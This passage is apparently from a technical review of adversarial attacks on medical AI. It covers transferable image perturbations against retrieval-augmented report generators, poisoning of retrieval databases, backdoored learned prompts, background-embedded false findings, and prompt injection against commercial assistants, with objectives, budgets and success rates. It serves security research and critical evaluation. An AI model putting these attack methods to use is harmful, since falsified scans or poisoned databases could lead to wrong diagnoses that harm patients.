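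penalty = average over j of ‖gⱼ − ḡ‖²

and the attacker minimises the average loss plus 0.1 times the penalty. The aim is a perturbation that has the same effect on every surrogate. However, the gradients belong to different embedding spaces. The tenth number in one encoder's embedding has no particular relation to the tenth number in another's, so the difference between gⱼ and ḡ is a poor measure of whether two models fail in the same way.

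The penalty may help for a simpler reason. Apart from the normalisation inside the cosine, each gradient equals

gⱼ = (pⱼ/τ)(tⱼ − w̄ⱼ)

where pⱼ is the correct report's share of the denominator in the loss and w̄ⱼ is a weighted average of the false reports' embeddings. In the example above, pⱼ falls from 0.68 to 0.20 as the attack succeeds. All the gradients shrink once the attack has fooled all the surrogates, and the penalty shrinks with them. It therefore puts extra pressure on any surrogate that still recognises the correct report, whether or not the embedding spaces correspond.

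The last component splits the surrogates into a training group and a held-out group. An inner loop adjusts the perturbation on the training group, using the loss and the penalty, and an outer loop refines it on the held-out group to imitate an attack on an unknown model. As printed, the algorithm takes five steps on the training group and then 100 on the held-out group, so the held-out models would dominate and the penalty would affect only the first five steps. Shang and colleagues may instead have repeated the five inner steps in each of 100 rounds, as the names of the loops suggest. Either way, the attack uses gradients from the held-out surrogates, so only the retrievers in the target system can test whether it transfers.

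### How often the attack succeeded

Shang and colleagues attacked 100 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with reports. The target systems used one of three encoders for retrieval (PMC-CLIP, MONET or BiomedCLIP) and either LLaVA or LLaVA-Med to write the report. An attack succeeded if another language model, DeepSeek, classified the generated report as describing the disease. DeepSeek's classifications matched the majority view of three medically trained annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports, so scoring errors probably didn't distort the results much.

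The paper compares Medusa with two older attacks that also use several surrogates. ENS averages the surrogates' gradients, and SVRE adds a correction that reduces noise in the combined gradient. The table shows success rates for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med.

| Budget | Attack | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | ENS | 96% | 4% | 31% |
| 2/255 | SVRE | 95% | 4% | 27% |
| 2/255 | Medusa | 98% | 14% | 48% |
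| 8/255 | ENS | 96% | 2% | 31% |
| 8/255 | SVRE | 93% | 2% | 27% |
| 8/255 | Medusa | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| 32/255 | ENS | 97% | 2% | 28% |
| 32/255 | SVRE | 98% | 10% | 39% |
| 32/255 | Medusa | 99% | 87% | 93% |

In their abstract, Shang and colleagues claim an average success rate above 90% across language models and retrievers "under appropriate parameter configuration". The next table shows Medusa's published results averaged over the three retrievers.

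| Budget | Pneumonia, LLaVA-Med | Pneumonia, LLaVA | Oedema, LLaVA-Med | Oedema, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 53% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 8/255 | 76% | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| 32/255 | 93% | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Only one of the twelve averages exceeds 90%, and it comes from the largest budget, which lets each pixel value change by up to an eighth of the full range in either direction. The average over both tasks and both language models is 85% at that budget and 70% at 8/255, a more common limit. Both are still high for an attacker without the target's weights. Input transformations such as compression weakened the attack but did not stop it.

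The rates are also imprecise. With 100 images, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, which is enough to explain why Medusa's success on MONET dropped from 63% to 57% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

### Why every attack worked on PMC-CLIP

With a perturbation budget of 2/255, all three attacks caused at least 95% of normal X-rays to be reported as pneumonia when PMC-CLIP did the retrieval and LLaVA-Med generated the text. Raising the budget to 32/255 made almost no difference. For oedema, the rates at 2/255 were between 79% and 83%. If neither the attack method nor the perturbation size matters, the surrogates' gradients may not matter much.

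PMC-CLIP may place chest X-rays so close together that almost any disturbance changes which reports are nearest. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that anatomy varies little between patients, so embeddings of chest X-rays form tight clusters. Even if the system drew five reports at random from a database split evenly between pneumonia and normal reports, the language model would receive at least one pneumonia report about 97% of the time.

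Random retrieval is probably only part of the explanation, because Shang and colleagues describe the shift towards pneumonia reports on PMC-CLIP as already close to its maximum at a perturbation of 2/255. Some pneumonia reports may be the nearest match for almost any slightly altered X-ray. This would explain why ENS did so well even though its loss, as adapted for this study, only pushes the image away from its correct report, not towards pneumonia reports.

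Some of the false alarms might have occurred without an attack. If half of the test X-rays in the accuracy comparison showed pneumonia, the published accuracy (78.4%) and F1 score (0.807, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) imply that the system with PMC-CLIP and LLaVA-Med called about a third of normal X-rays pneumonia. Shang and colleagues attacked only images that the system had classified as normal, but they don't specify whether this had to be true with every retriever. With MONET, the system evidently did classify the images as normal, since ENS produced pneumonia reports for only 2% to 4% of them.

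Shang and colleagues do not report results for PMC-CLIP on the same 100 images unaltered or with random noise of up to 2/255. These two simple controls would settle much of the question, and without them the figures for PMC-CLIP are weak evidence of transfer.

The other two retrievers, MONET and BiomedCLIP, provide better evidence. Averaged over both tasks and both language models, Medusa's success on them rose from 28% at 2/255 to 59% at 8/255 and 82% at 32/255. ENS, which also uses gradients, stayed near 15% throughout, so random noise is unlikely to explain Medusa's increase.

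### What the components contribute

Shang and colleagues removed two components at a budget of 8/255. The table again uses pneumonia reports written by LLaVA-Med, with ENS for comparison.

| Version | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Medusa | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| Without the general-purpose CLIP surrogate | 92% | 62% | 63% |
| Without the invariance penalty | 89% | 58% | 59% |
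| Without both | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| ENS | 96% | 2% | 31% |

Adding general-purpose CLIP raised success by 6, 1 and 3 points here, and by 6, 7 and 3 points when LLaVA wrote the reports. Each difference is small for a sample of 100 images, but all six are increases, so the benefit is probably real. The penalty had a somewhat larger effect of 5 to 11 points.

Neither component explains Medusa's lead over the older attacks, since with both removed it still reached 51% on MONET, where ENS reached 2%. The objective is a more likely reason. ENS might make the system swap one normal report for another, which would satisfy its loss but count as a failure in this study. Medusa optimizes directly for pneumonia, the output the study counts as a success. Shang and colleagues did not run ENS with Medusa's loss, which would show how much the rest of the method adds, and they did not test Medusa without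 the held-out loop.

No version used general-purpose CLIP as the only surrogate, so we can't tell whether the attacker needed medical surrogates. This matters for claim (c), that separately trained foundation models learn similar features. If CLIP alone did nearly as well, we wouldn't need shared medical features to explain the transfer.

### Which models were really held out

Shang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of their surrogates. They list three medical models (MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT) and general-purpose CLIP, but they also describe a leave-one-out scheme in which one model is the target retriever and "the other two" are surrogates. The scheme makes sense only if the surrogates were the remaining retrievers, so that an attack on PMC-CLIP would use MONET and BiomedCLIP. In both versions, the attacker never uses the target's weights. But in the second, some surrogates are more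 similar to the target, because PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP were both trained on figures from PubMed Central.

The architectures overlap even if the first account is correct. Shang and colleagues write in the main text that the surrogates' architectures are completely different from the retrievers'. In the appendix, they acknowledge that some image encoders may match, and they list ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, for PMC-CLIP and three of the four surrogates. They list a larger vision transformer for BiomedCLIP and a convolutional network for MONET. Attack success at 2/255 is highest on PMC-CLIP, followed by BiomedCLIP and then MONET, which suggests that a shared architecture may have helped on PMC-CLIP. But the list may be unreliable, since the public release of BiomedCLIP also uses ViT-B/16.

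The appendix also states that no surrogate was trained on the same dataset as a retriever. The listed datasets do have different names, but the list covers only fine-tuning data. For LoVT, the listed dataset is ROCO, a collection of radiology figures from PubMed Central. The training images for PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP also come from PubMed Central, so some images could appear in the training data of both a surrogate and a retriever.

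Another overlap may have made the attack harder. According to the appendix, MONET was trained on MIMIC-CXR, the source of the test X-rays and of many reports in the database. MONET was the most accurate retriever on clean images and the most resistant to the attack, possibly because it was trained on similar pairs of X-rays and reports. Shang and colleagues kept the test images separate from the database but do not mention separating them from MONET's training data.

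The study shows that a perturbation can mislead encoders whose weights the attacker did not use, but it can't establish how much those encoders can differ from the surrogates before the attack fails.

### Altered images in the database

Medusa changes the image a user submits, so each attack affects one scan. An attacker who can add entries to the database could affect many patients. *How to Make Medical AI Systems Safer* explores this risk by injecting adversarial image-text pairs into a simulated system that accepts periodic updates from users.

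Yang and colleagues studied a system that retrieves similar images and their attached reports. Their attack, M3Att, plants altered images with misleading reports in the database. The attacker doesn't know which scans users will submit, so M3Att groups a sample of the database's images into 40 clusters and plants one image for each. If f is the image encoder and μ is the average embedding of 50 images near a cluster's centre, the attacker alters an image x by a perturbation δ, limited to 16/255, to maximise cos(f(x + δ), μ). The system should then retrieve the planted image for new scans that resemble the cluster.

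The errors in the attached reports are subtle, because a language model might correct obvious ones from its own knowledge. For example, a report may misstate the severity of a finding or replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common.

The planted entries made up less than 1% of the database and lowered task performance by 8.78% on average, but the effect varied between tasks. Yang and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. On images of colorectal polyps, GPT-5 scored 69 with a clean database, about 49 with a poisoned one, and 30 in the cases where it received a planted entry. On yes/no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 94 before the attack and between 92 and 94 afterwards, depending on the retriever.

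Yang and colleagues argue that the attack should carry over to other systems because the clusters reflect the data and not a particular model, but they did not test this with a surrogate. In their two settings, the attacker either has the retriever's gradients or estimates them through repeated queries. Estimating them requires access to the encoder's embeddings or similarity scores, which an ordinary user of a medical assistant might not have. Researchers could test for transfer by computing the planted images on CLIP and adding them to a database that uses SigLIP, another retriever in the study.

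### Backdoors that move between models

In a transfer attack, the attacker changes only the target system's input, whereas a backdoor requires tampering with the system before anyone uses it. The system then works normally until an image contains a particular trigger. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor made for one medical image-text model also works on another.

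The backdoor is in a learned prompt. To classify a scan, the model compares it with a phrase such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia", and developers can replace the words before the class name with a short sequence of trainable vectors. They train these vectors on a few labelled images and leave both encoders frozen. The prompt is small and easy to share, so a hospital might download one from a public repository or pay a company to make it.

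An attacker who trains the prompt can optimise it together with a noise pattern δ:

minimise Σ L(f(x; p), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(B(x); p), y*) over poisoned images, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Here p is the prompt, y the correct class and y* the class the attacker wants. B(x) is the image with δ added and a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the bottom-left corner. The first sum keeps the system accurate on ordinary scans, and the second links the trigger to the chosen class. On a set of COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP was 84.1% accurate on clean images with a backdoored prompt and 84.3% with a clean prompt, so testing on clean scans would not have revealed the backdoor. With the backdoored prompt, it assigned every triggered image to the attacker's class.

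Khan and colleagues then moved the prompt and the trigger to a second model without further training. They used two measures:

clean accuracy difference (CAD) = accuracy with a prompt made on the target − accuracy with the transferred prompt

backdoor accuracy difference (BAD) = backdoor success when made on the target − backdoor success after transfer

A BAD value near zero means that a backdoor lost little effectiveness when transferred. BAD was below 0.1 for transfers from MedCLIP to BiomedCLIP. Backdoors made directly on BiomedCLIP succeeded on at least 99.6% of triggered images, so the transferred ones still succeeded on roughly 90% or more. Backdoors transferred from BiomedCLIP to MedCLIP weakened considerably.

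This asymmetry may reflect how easy BiomedCLIP is to backdoor. BadNets, an older method that uses a fixed patch as its trigger, succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered X-rays with BiomedCLIP but on only 28% to 51% with MedCLIP. A model that reacts strongly to a simple patch may also react to a trigger made on another model, even if the two models learned different features.

Khan and colleagues also transferred backdoors between two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet. Transfer was about equally strong in both directions but depended on the dataset. It was weakest on Kather, a set of colorectal tissue images, and strongest on DigestPath, a set for detecting tumours of the digestive system. Both models are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's CLIP, so the results are limited evidence about transfer between models that different groups trained from scratch.

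On DigestPath, BAD was near zero although clean accuracy fell substantially. BAD can be low even if the trigger no longer works. If the transferred prompt made the second model assign most images to the attacker's class, with or without the trigger, clean accuracy would drop and nearly every triggered image would still count as a success. Reporting how often clean images from other classes are assigned to the attacker's class would show whether this happened.

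Khan and colleagues moved the noise pattern and the prompt together to a second model. Their results show that a compromised prompt can carry its backdoor to a model on which the attacker never trained it, which is another way shared components can spread a weakness. They don't show whether the noise alone would mislead a model that nobody had tampered with. For transfer attacks, the most useful experiment would test this by moving only the noise pattern and keeping the second model's own clean prompt.

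## Medical assistants and commercial models

Commercial assistants such as GPT-5 are a natural test of transfer attacks because their weights are secret. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) ran a large medical test of this kind with their MedFocusLeak attack. They computed perturbations on four public, non-medical CLIP models and showed the altered scans to six assistants. The attack changes only the background of the scan, not the area a doctor would examine.

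### How MedFocusLeak works

The attack begins when a language model, which Ghosh and colleagues call GPT 4.0, falsifies the correct findings by changing a few words, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The software prints the false findings on a blank white image, then refines the image and the wording in turn. The attack then alters the scan to imitate the resulting reference image. The paper describes the refinement inconsistently. According to the text, it disrupts the image's features as much as possible, but the printed formulas would make the features more similar.

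MedSAM then outlines the diagnostically important part of the scan, and the attack picks the ten largest square patches outside it. Let M be 1 inside these patches and 0 elsewhere, r the reference image, E a surrogate's image encoder and τ a random crop. The first objective is

L_align = − average over τ of cos( E(τ(x + M ⊙ δ)), E(τ(r)) ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255

Minimising it moves the scan's embedding towards that of the printed sentence. Each of the 300 steps randomly crops and resizes both images, which keeps the pattern from depending on one exact position.

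The second objective concerns the attention weights. If A_patches is the total attention on the altered patches and A_rest the attention on everything else, then

L_attn = log A_rest − log A_patches

If the patches start with 20% of the attention, the loss is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. It falls to 0 when they receive half and to −1.39 when they receive 80%. The attack minimises a weighted sum of L_align and L_attn, so it both embeds content in the background and tries to increase the assistant's attention to it.

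Ghosh and colleagues take the attention weights from the last block that fuses image and text, but it is unclear which model supplies them. CLIP encodes images and text separately and has no such block, so another, unnamed model may have been involved. MedSAM is also a medical model, but it only determines where the perturbation goes.

### Scoring by a language model

For each scan, Ghosh and colleagues gave the assistant the same prompt twice, once with the original image and once with the altered one. GPT 4.0 then compared the two answers and rated the change from 0 to 1. Under its instructions, a score of 0.9 or above means the second answer still describes the same kind of scan but changes a critical diagnostic detail. A score of 0.4 to 0.6 means the change is ambiguous or very minor, and 0.2 to 0.3 means the two answers have the same clinical meaning. The score should be close to 0 if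 the second answer describes a different type of scan or adds unrelated findings.

A score of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that 48% of patients would get a wrong diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues sometimes call the measure a success rate, but they give no threshold for success. If the score is an average, 0.48 could mean that about half the answers changed critically, or that nearly all changed ambiguously.

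The judge also receives neither the scan nor the correct findings. If an assistant missed a tumour on the original scan but found it on the altered one, the judge could count this correction as a successful attack. GPT 4.0 also wrote the false findings, so it may be biased towards rating its own kind of edit as clinically important.

*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025), a framework for scoring the vulnerability of medical assistants, used two judges to avoid depending on one. It converted their ratings into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a rating is above or below that judge's average. If one judge averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a rating of 0.8 from the first and 0.6 from the second both become +1. This corrects for a judge that is generally harsh or lenient, but not for an error that both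 judges share. The judge in Shang and colleagues' Medusa study had the simpler task of deciding whether a report described a particular disease.

### Results on six assistants

The test used 1,000 images with known findings: X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammograms and skin photographs. The table gives the judge's average scores for MedFocusLeak and for the best of five older transfer attacks on each assistant.

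| Assistant | Type | Best older attack | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | General, open weights | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | General, open weights | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical, open weights | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, open weights | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | Commercial | 0.40 | 0.48 |

MedFocusLeak scored highest everywhere, but by only 0.05 to 0.10. Ghosh and colleagues claim a much larger gain on GPT-5, where they say it nearly doubled a combined score (the judge's score multiplied by the similarity of the two images). They base this claim on a score of 0.225 for the best older attack, but their results table gives 0.330. The table is more credible because its figure matches the product of its two components (0.40 × 0.83). With that figure, the combined score rises from 0.33 to 0.40, or by about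 a fifth.

Medical training gave no consistent protection. BioMedLlama-Vision was almost as vulnerable as the general open models, while MedVLM-R1 was the most resistant of the six. Results for one assistant could also vary greatly with the type of scan. BioMedLlama-Vision scored 0.29 on mammograms and 0.93 on MRI, whereas GPT-5 stayed between 0.45 and 0.51. (For both models, the ultrasound results carry the label "predicted", with no explanation of whether anyone measured them.)

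Ghosh and colleagues suggest that MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resist attacks better because they reason before answering. The comparison is weak because these models differ from the others in many other ways. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested the idea more directly on everyday photographs by changing only how much a model reasoned. Their attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and on 70% with high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not consistently help Claude Opus 4.8 either. If the attack corrupts a model's view of the image, more reasoning may just add detail to a wrong description.

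The MedFocusLeak study reports neither a comparison with random noise nor a score for the difference between two answers to the same clean scan. These baselines are needed because even a small change in wording, such as from "mild" to "moderate", can produce a high score. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, cutting the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 4/255 lowered the score only from 0.48 to 0.33. Either the attack keeps about two-thirds of its effect with a very faint pattern, or some of the score reflects differences that would have appeared without an attack.

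### General surrogates, medical targets

Three of the surrogates were OpenAI's CLIP models, and the fourth was a larger CLIP model that the LAION project trained on its own collection of two billion image-text pairs. Ghosh and colleagues removed each in turn. The table gives only the judge's score, because they calculated the combined score differently in this experiment.

| Surrogates | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
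|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Without OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Without OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Without OpenAI's ViT-B/16 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Without LAION's ViT-G/14 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Without the LAION model, the attack almost stopped working on Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1. This suggests that ordinary variation between answers adds little to these two assistants' scores, since that variation would have been present in this version too. But that is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.33 at 4/255. One possible explanation is that the weaker ensemble made the assistants describe something so unrelated that the judge scored it near 0. Scoring pairs of answers to unaltered scans would resolve this.

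The ablation also raises a question about the comparison with M-Attack, one of the five older attacks, which matches random crops in much the same way but can alter the whole image. According to Nie and colleagues, M-Attack normally uses three surrogates: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the LAION model. MedFocusLeak without ViT-L/14 uses the same three. It scored 0.52 on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.31 on Gemini and 0.36 on MedVLM-R1, against 0.66, 0.31 and 0.33 for M-Attack. If Ghosh and colleagues ran M-Attack with its usual surrogates, much of MedFocusLeak's lead may come from having a fourth. The attention objective seems to help too, since removing it while keeping all four surrogates lowered the score on Gemini from 0.46 to 0.27. (Ghosh and colleagues give slightly different scores for the full attack in different experiments.)

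The choice of surrogates is the most interesting part of the study for claim (c), that separately trained foundation models learn similar features. The surrogates are general CLIP models, which learned from captioned web images. Those images probably include some scans, but the models were not trained specifically to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. If perturbations computed on them mislead medical assistants, the two kinds of model most likely share general visual features, such as edges, textures and letter shapes, rather than a representation of disease.

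Nie and colleagues provide some independent evidence of shared general features. They compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models agree on which images resemble each other. If X and Y contain the two models' features for the same images, one row per image and with the averages subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if one model's features are a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other's. On 1,000 photographs with captions, the LAION ViT-G/14 model that mattered most in MedFocusLeak resembled the image encoder of InternVL 3.5 in several of its late layers, and some earlier pairs of these layers matched better than the final pair. Nobody has reported the same measurement on scans for the assistants in the MedFocusLeak study.

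The medical targets also had general training. BioMedLlama-Vision, for example, is a general model that received further medical training, so it may have kept many of its earlier features. An assistant whose image encoder was trained only on scans could respond differently. Repeating the attack with BiomedCLIP in place of one general surrogate would show whether medical features make the attack more effective. If they don't, a hospital gains little by keeping its medical model's weights private, because an attacker doesn't need them.

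### Reading a message or misreading the anatomy

The reference image in MedFocusLeak is a picture of a sentence, so the assistant might read traces of the false findings in the background as words and repeat them in its report. This would be close to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text or instructions in the input. Alternatively, the perturbation could cause a wrong report by distorting how the assistant perceives the organ or lesion, which, unlike repeating the text, would be a failure to interpret anatomy.

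One ablation gives the first explanation some support. Ghosh and colleagues compared the full attack with versions that used only the text part or only the image part of the reference.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The text-only attack outperformed the image-only attack on all three assistants, and on MedVLM-R1 it did almost as well as the full attack. The paper doesn't describe how these two reduced versions were built, so it is hard to know exactly what the text contributed.

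The location of the perturbation supports the same conclusion. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that background is a poor place for a transferable perturbation. In tests on photographs, different models focused on different parts of an image, and covering the regions most relevant to the image's caption spoiled a model's description far more than covering random regions. The paper's attack therefore concentrates on those regions. It is meant to destroy what the image shows, whereas MedFocusLeak is meant to add something. A model's description of a lesion depends on the part of the image that shows it, so an attacker has to alter that part to erase the lesion but could add a message almost anywhere.

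One published example fits the second explanation better. An assistant described a mass in the left temporal lobe, possibly a tumour, when given the original MRI scan, but reported a normal brain with no abnormal masses when given the altered one. The false findings were supposed to differ from the true ones by only a few words, so we might expect an assistant that had read them to move the mass to the right side or change its size. A normal report looks more like a missed lesion, although a single example can't rule out that the planted sentence denied the mass.

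Checking the existing answers for the planted findings could help show whether the assistants read the printed sentence. The judge was not given those findings, so its scores don't show whether the assistants repeated the error the attacker chose or made a different one. Frequent repetition would suggest that they read the sentence, though an attack that conveyed its meaning without its letters could produce the same result. A stronger test would replace the printed sentence with a real scan that shows the false finding. If the attack then failed, the printed words were probably essential.

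### Class labels and human ratings

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a smaller test, on 100 chest X-rays, without the language-model judge. Each assistant chose a diagnostic category, and the attack succeeded if the choice was wrong. MedFocusLeak again had the highest success rate on every assistant, exceeding 90% on BioMedLlama-Vision. But Ghosh and colleagues don't report the assistants' accuracy on the unaltered X-rays, so some of these errors may not be due to the attack.

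Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, also rated 30 altered images per type of scan for each of three attacks. They used five-point scales on which higher scores favour the attacker.

| Attack | Harm from the altered text | Image quality preserved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocusLeak | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The ratings don't really support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that MedFocusLeak is stealthy enough to deceive human experts. On the scale for image quality, 5 means the altered image is indistinguishable from the original, and 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image can still be interpreted. The average rating was 3.5, which is much closer to noticeable. The raters presumably knew they were looking for damage, so a busy radiologist might notice less, but the study didn't test that.

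The interns' ratings also differ from the language-model judge's scores. The interns rated FOA-Attack's texts slightly more harmful than M-Attack's, but the judge gave FOA-Attack a lower average across the six assistants (0.40 against 0.48) and only 0.07 on GPT-5. FOA-Attack visibly distorts scans, and it may have pushed GPT-5's answers so far from the original subject that the judge scored them as failures. The score measures how plausible the wrong answer is, so a low score is defensible for an answer that a doctor would probably notice. It doesn't show that GPT-5 is robust to the attack.

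### Two smaller medical tests

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, compared MedGemma, Google's open medical model, with three commercial assistants. They used 18 images of cancers confirmed under the microscope, three from each of six types of imaging. White-box attacks on MedGemma succeeded more than 80% of the time. The transfer attacks used OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP, another general image-text model, as surrogates, so the results below don't show transfer from MedGemma to other assistants. The study also tested prompt injection, with malicious instructions placed in the text or visibly in the image.

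| Assistant | Prompt injection | Transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable to prompt injection but fairly resistant to perturbations, so a model that is vulnerable to one attack is not necessarily vulnerable to the other. MedGemma was misled least often by prompt injection and second most often by transfer attacks. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training helps against injected instructions, but results from a single medical model can't establish this.

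The sample is very small, at 18 images. A rate of 37% isn't possible with 18 yes-or-no results, so the study must have pooled several attempts per image. All four transfer rates would fit 54 attempts, for example one with each surrogate on each image. However, attempts on the same image are not independent, and with 18 cases a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 23 points. GPT-5 was probably more vulnerable than Claude 4 Sonnet here, but the order of GPT-5 and MedGemma could easily be chance. The results also don't separate BiomedCLIP from the two general surrogates, so they don't show whether a medical surrogate helps.

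In the other small test, Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 with 100 chest X-rays, 25 each labelled normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. Their method first asks GPT-4o for a caption and uses CLIP to score how relevant each pixel is to it. If m is a pixel's relevance and m̄ the average relevance, the pixel may change by up to

rε + (1 − r) · ε · m/m̄

with r = 0.2 and ε = 8/255. A pixel with no relevance may change by 1.6/255, but one with three times the average relevance may change by 20.8/255. The stated budget of 8/255 is therefore an average limit, and the relevant parts of the lung can change by much more than in the other attacks at 8/255. Within these limits, the attack pushes the image's embedding away from both its original position and the caption.

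GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of the altered X-rays. Zhang and colleagues call this alarming, but they don't report how many it misdiagnosed before the attack. In their experiments on photographs, they counted only answers that were initially correct, but for the X-rays they counted any misdiagnosis as a success. The 61% may therefore include many mistakes that the attack did not cause.

The categories overlap, so mistakes are likely even before the attack. The prompt defines lung opacity as any abnormal opacity, which would also include the typical signs of COVID-19 and viral pneumonia. In the published example, the attack changes the answer from lung opacity to COVID-19, which Zhang and colleagues describe as hard to tell apart. A change from normal to COVID-19 would be more convincing. The test still shows that such an attack needs no medical surrogate, because the default surrogate was a single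 general CLIP model.

### Attacks that rely on the target

Some attacks on medical assistants produce similar success rates without transferring between models. Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, looked for perturbations that keep working when the user changes the question. Their method alters the frequencies of the image, and it pits the perturbation δ against a learnable piece of text c. In outline, the search solves

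max over δ, min over c, of L(f(x + δ, c), y)

where f is the assistant and y the correct answer. The text is adjusted to help the assistant answer correctly, and the perturbation has to defeat even the most helpful text the search finds. A perturbation that survives this should depend less on how the user phrases the question. Across three medical assistants and four sets of questions, it succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline.

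The 67% is a rate of transfer across prompts, so it is not comparable with transfer rates between models. Hanif's *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models* describes the perturbation as optimised against the model's own learnable text, which means the attacker needs access to the assistant. Still, once a perturbation works on a hospital's assistant, the hospital can't count on varied questions to protect it.

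*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that needs no weights but does need the scores an assistant assigns to possible next words. For a multiple-choice question, let s(x) be the score of the correct answer. The attacker can estimate how the score changes in a direction u from two queries:

slope along u ≈ [ s(x + hu) − s(x − hu) ] / 2h

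where h is a small step. If the score is 0.58 on one side and 0.62 on the other, moving along u lowers it. An image with 150,528 pixel values has far too many directions to try, so the attack favours smooth, low-frequency patterns.

The attack changed more than 40% of initially correct answers on MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and the general model Qwen3-VL 4B. This figure is easier to interpret than the 61% for GPT-4.1 because it counts only initially correct answers. The attack worked better when it could change colours than when it could change only brightness, so greyscale scans may be somewhat harder targets. A provider can block this method by withholding the scores, but doing so would not affect a strict transfer attack.

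### Newer commercial models

Developers have since replaced the commercial models used in these medical tests, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus. The evidence on their successors comes from tests on everyday photographs, where transfer attacks still often succeed.

Nie and colleagues attacked 24 assistants with perturbations that steer an image towards the content of another photograph. They used the LAION model and two of the three OpenAI models from MedFocusLeak, but matched several late layers instead of only the last. Each assistant described both the altered image and the target photograph. A language-model judge then rated how similar the descriptions were, and a similarity above 0.5 counted as success.

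| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52% | 40% | 53% |
| 12/255 | 64% | 63% | 67% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

Unlike MedFocusLeak's judge, this judge measures whether the assistant reported what the attacker wanted. The same study also asked six commercial assistants factual questions with known answers about photographs. Their average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, so the judge alone does not explain the high success rates.

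The perturbation budget can change which model looks safer. At 8/255, M-Attack succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 4% on Claude 4.6. At 16/255, the rates were 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. The low rates for Claude in the 18-case medical study are therefore weak evidence that Claude models resist transfer attacks in general.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models in the revised version of *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They found that two overlapping crops of an image can give M-Attack almost unrelated gradients, because a shift of a few pixels changes what falls into each of a vision transformer's patches. Their improved attack, which averages the gradients over several crops, raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.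 M-Attack had exceeded 90% on the much older GPT-4o, so OpenAI's newer models seem harder to mislead with the same attack, though the improved attack recovers part of the difference. In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the altered images look more natural. They report that their attack also works on GPT-5 and Grok-4.

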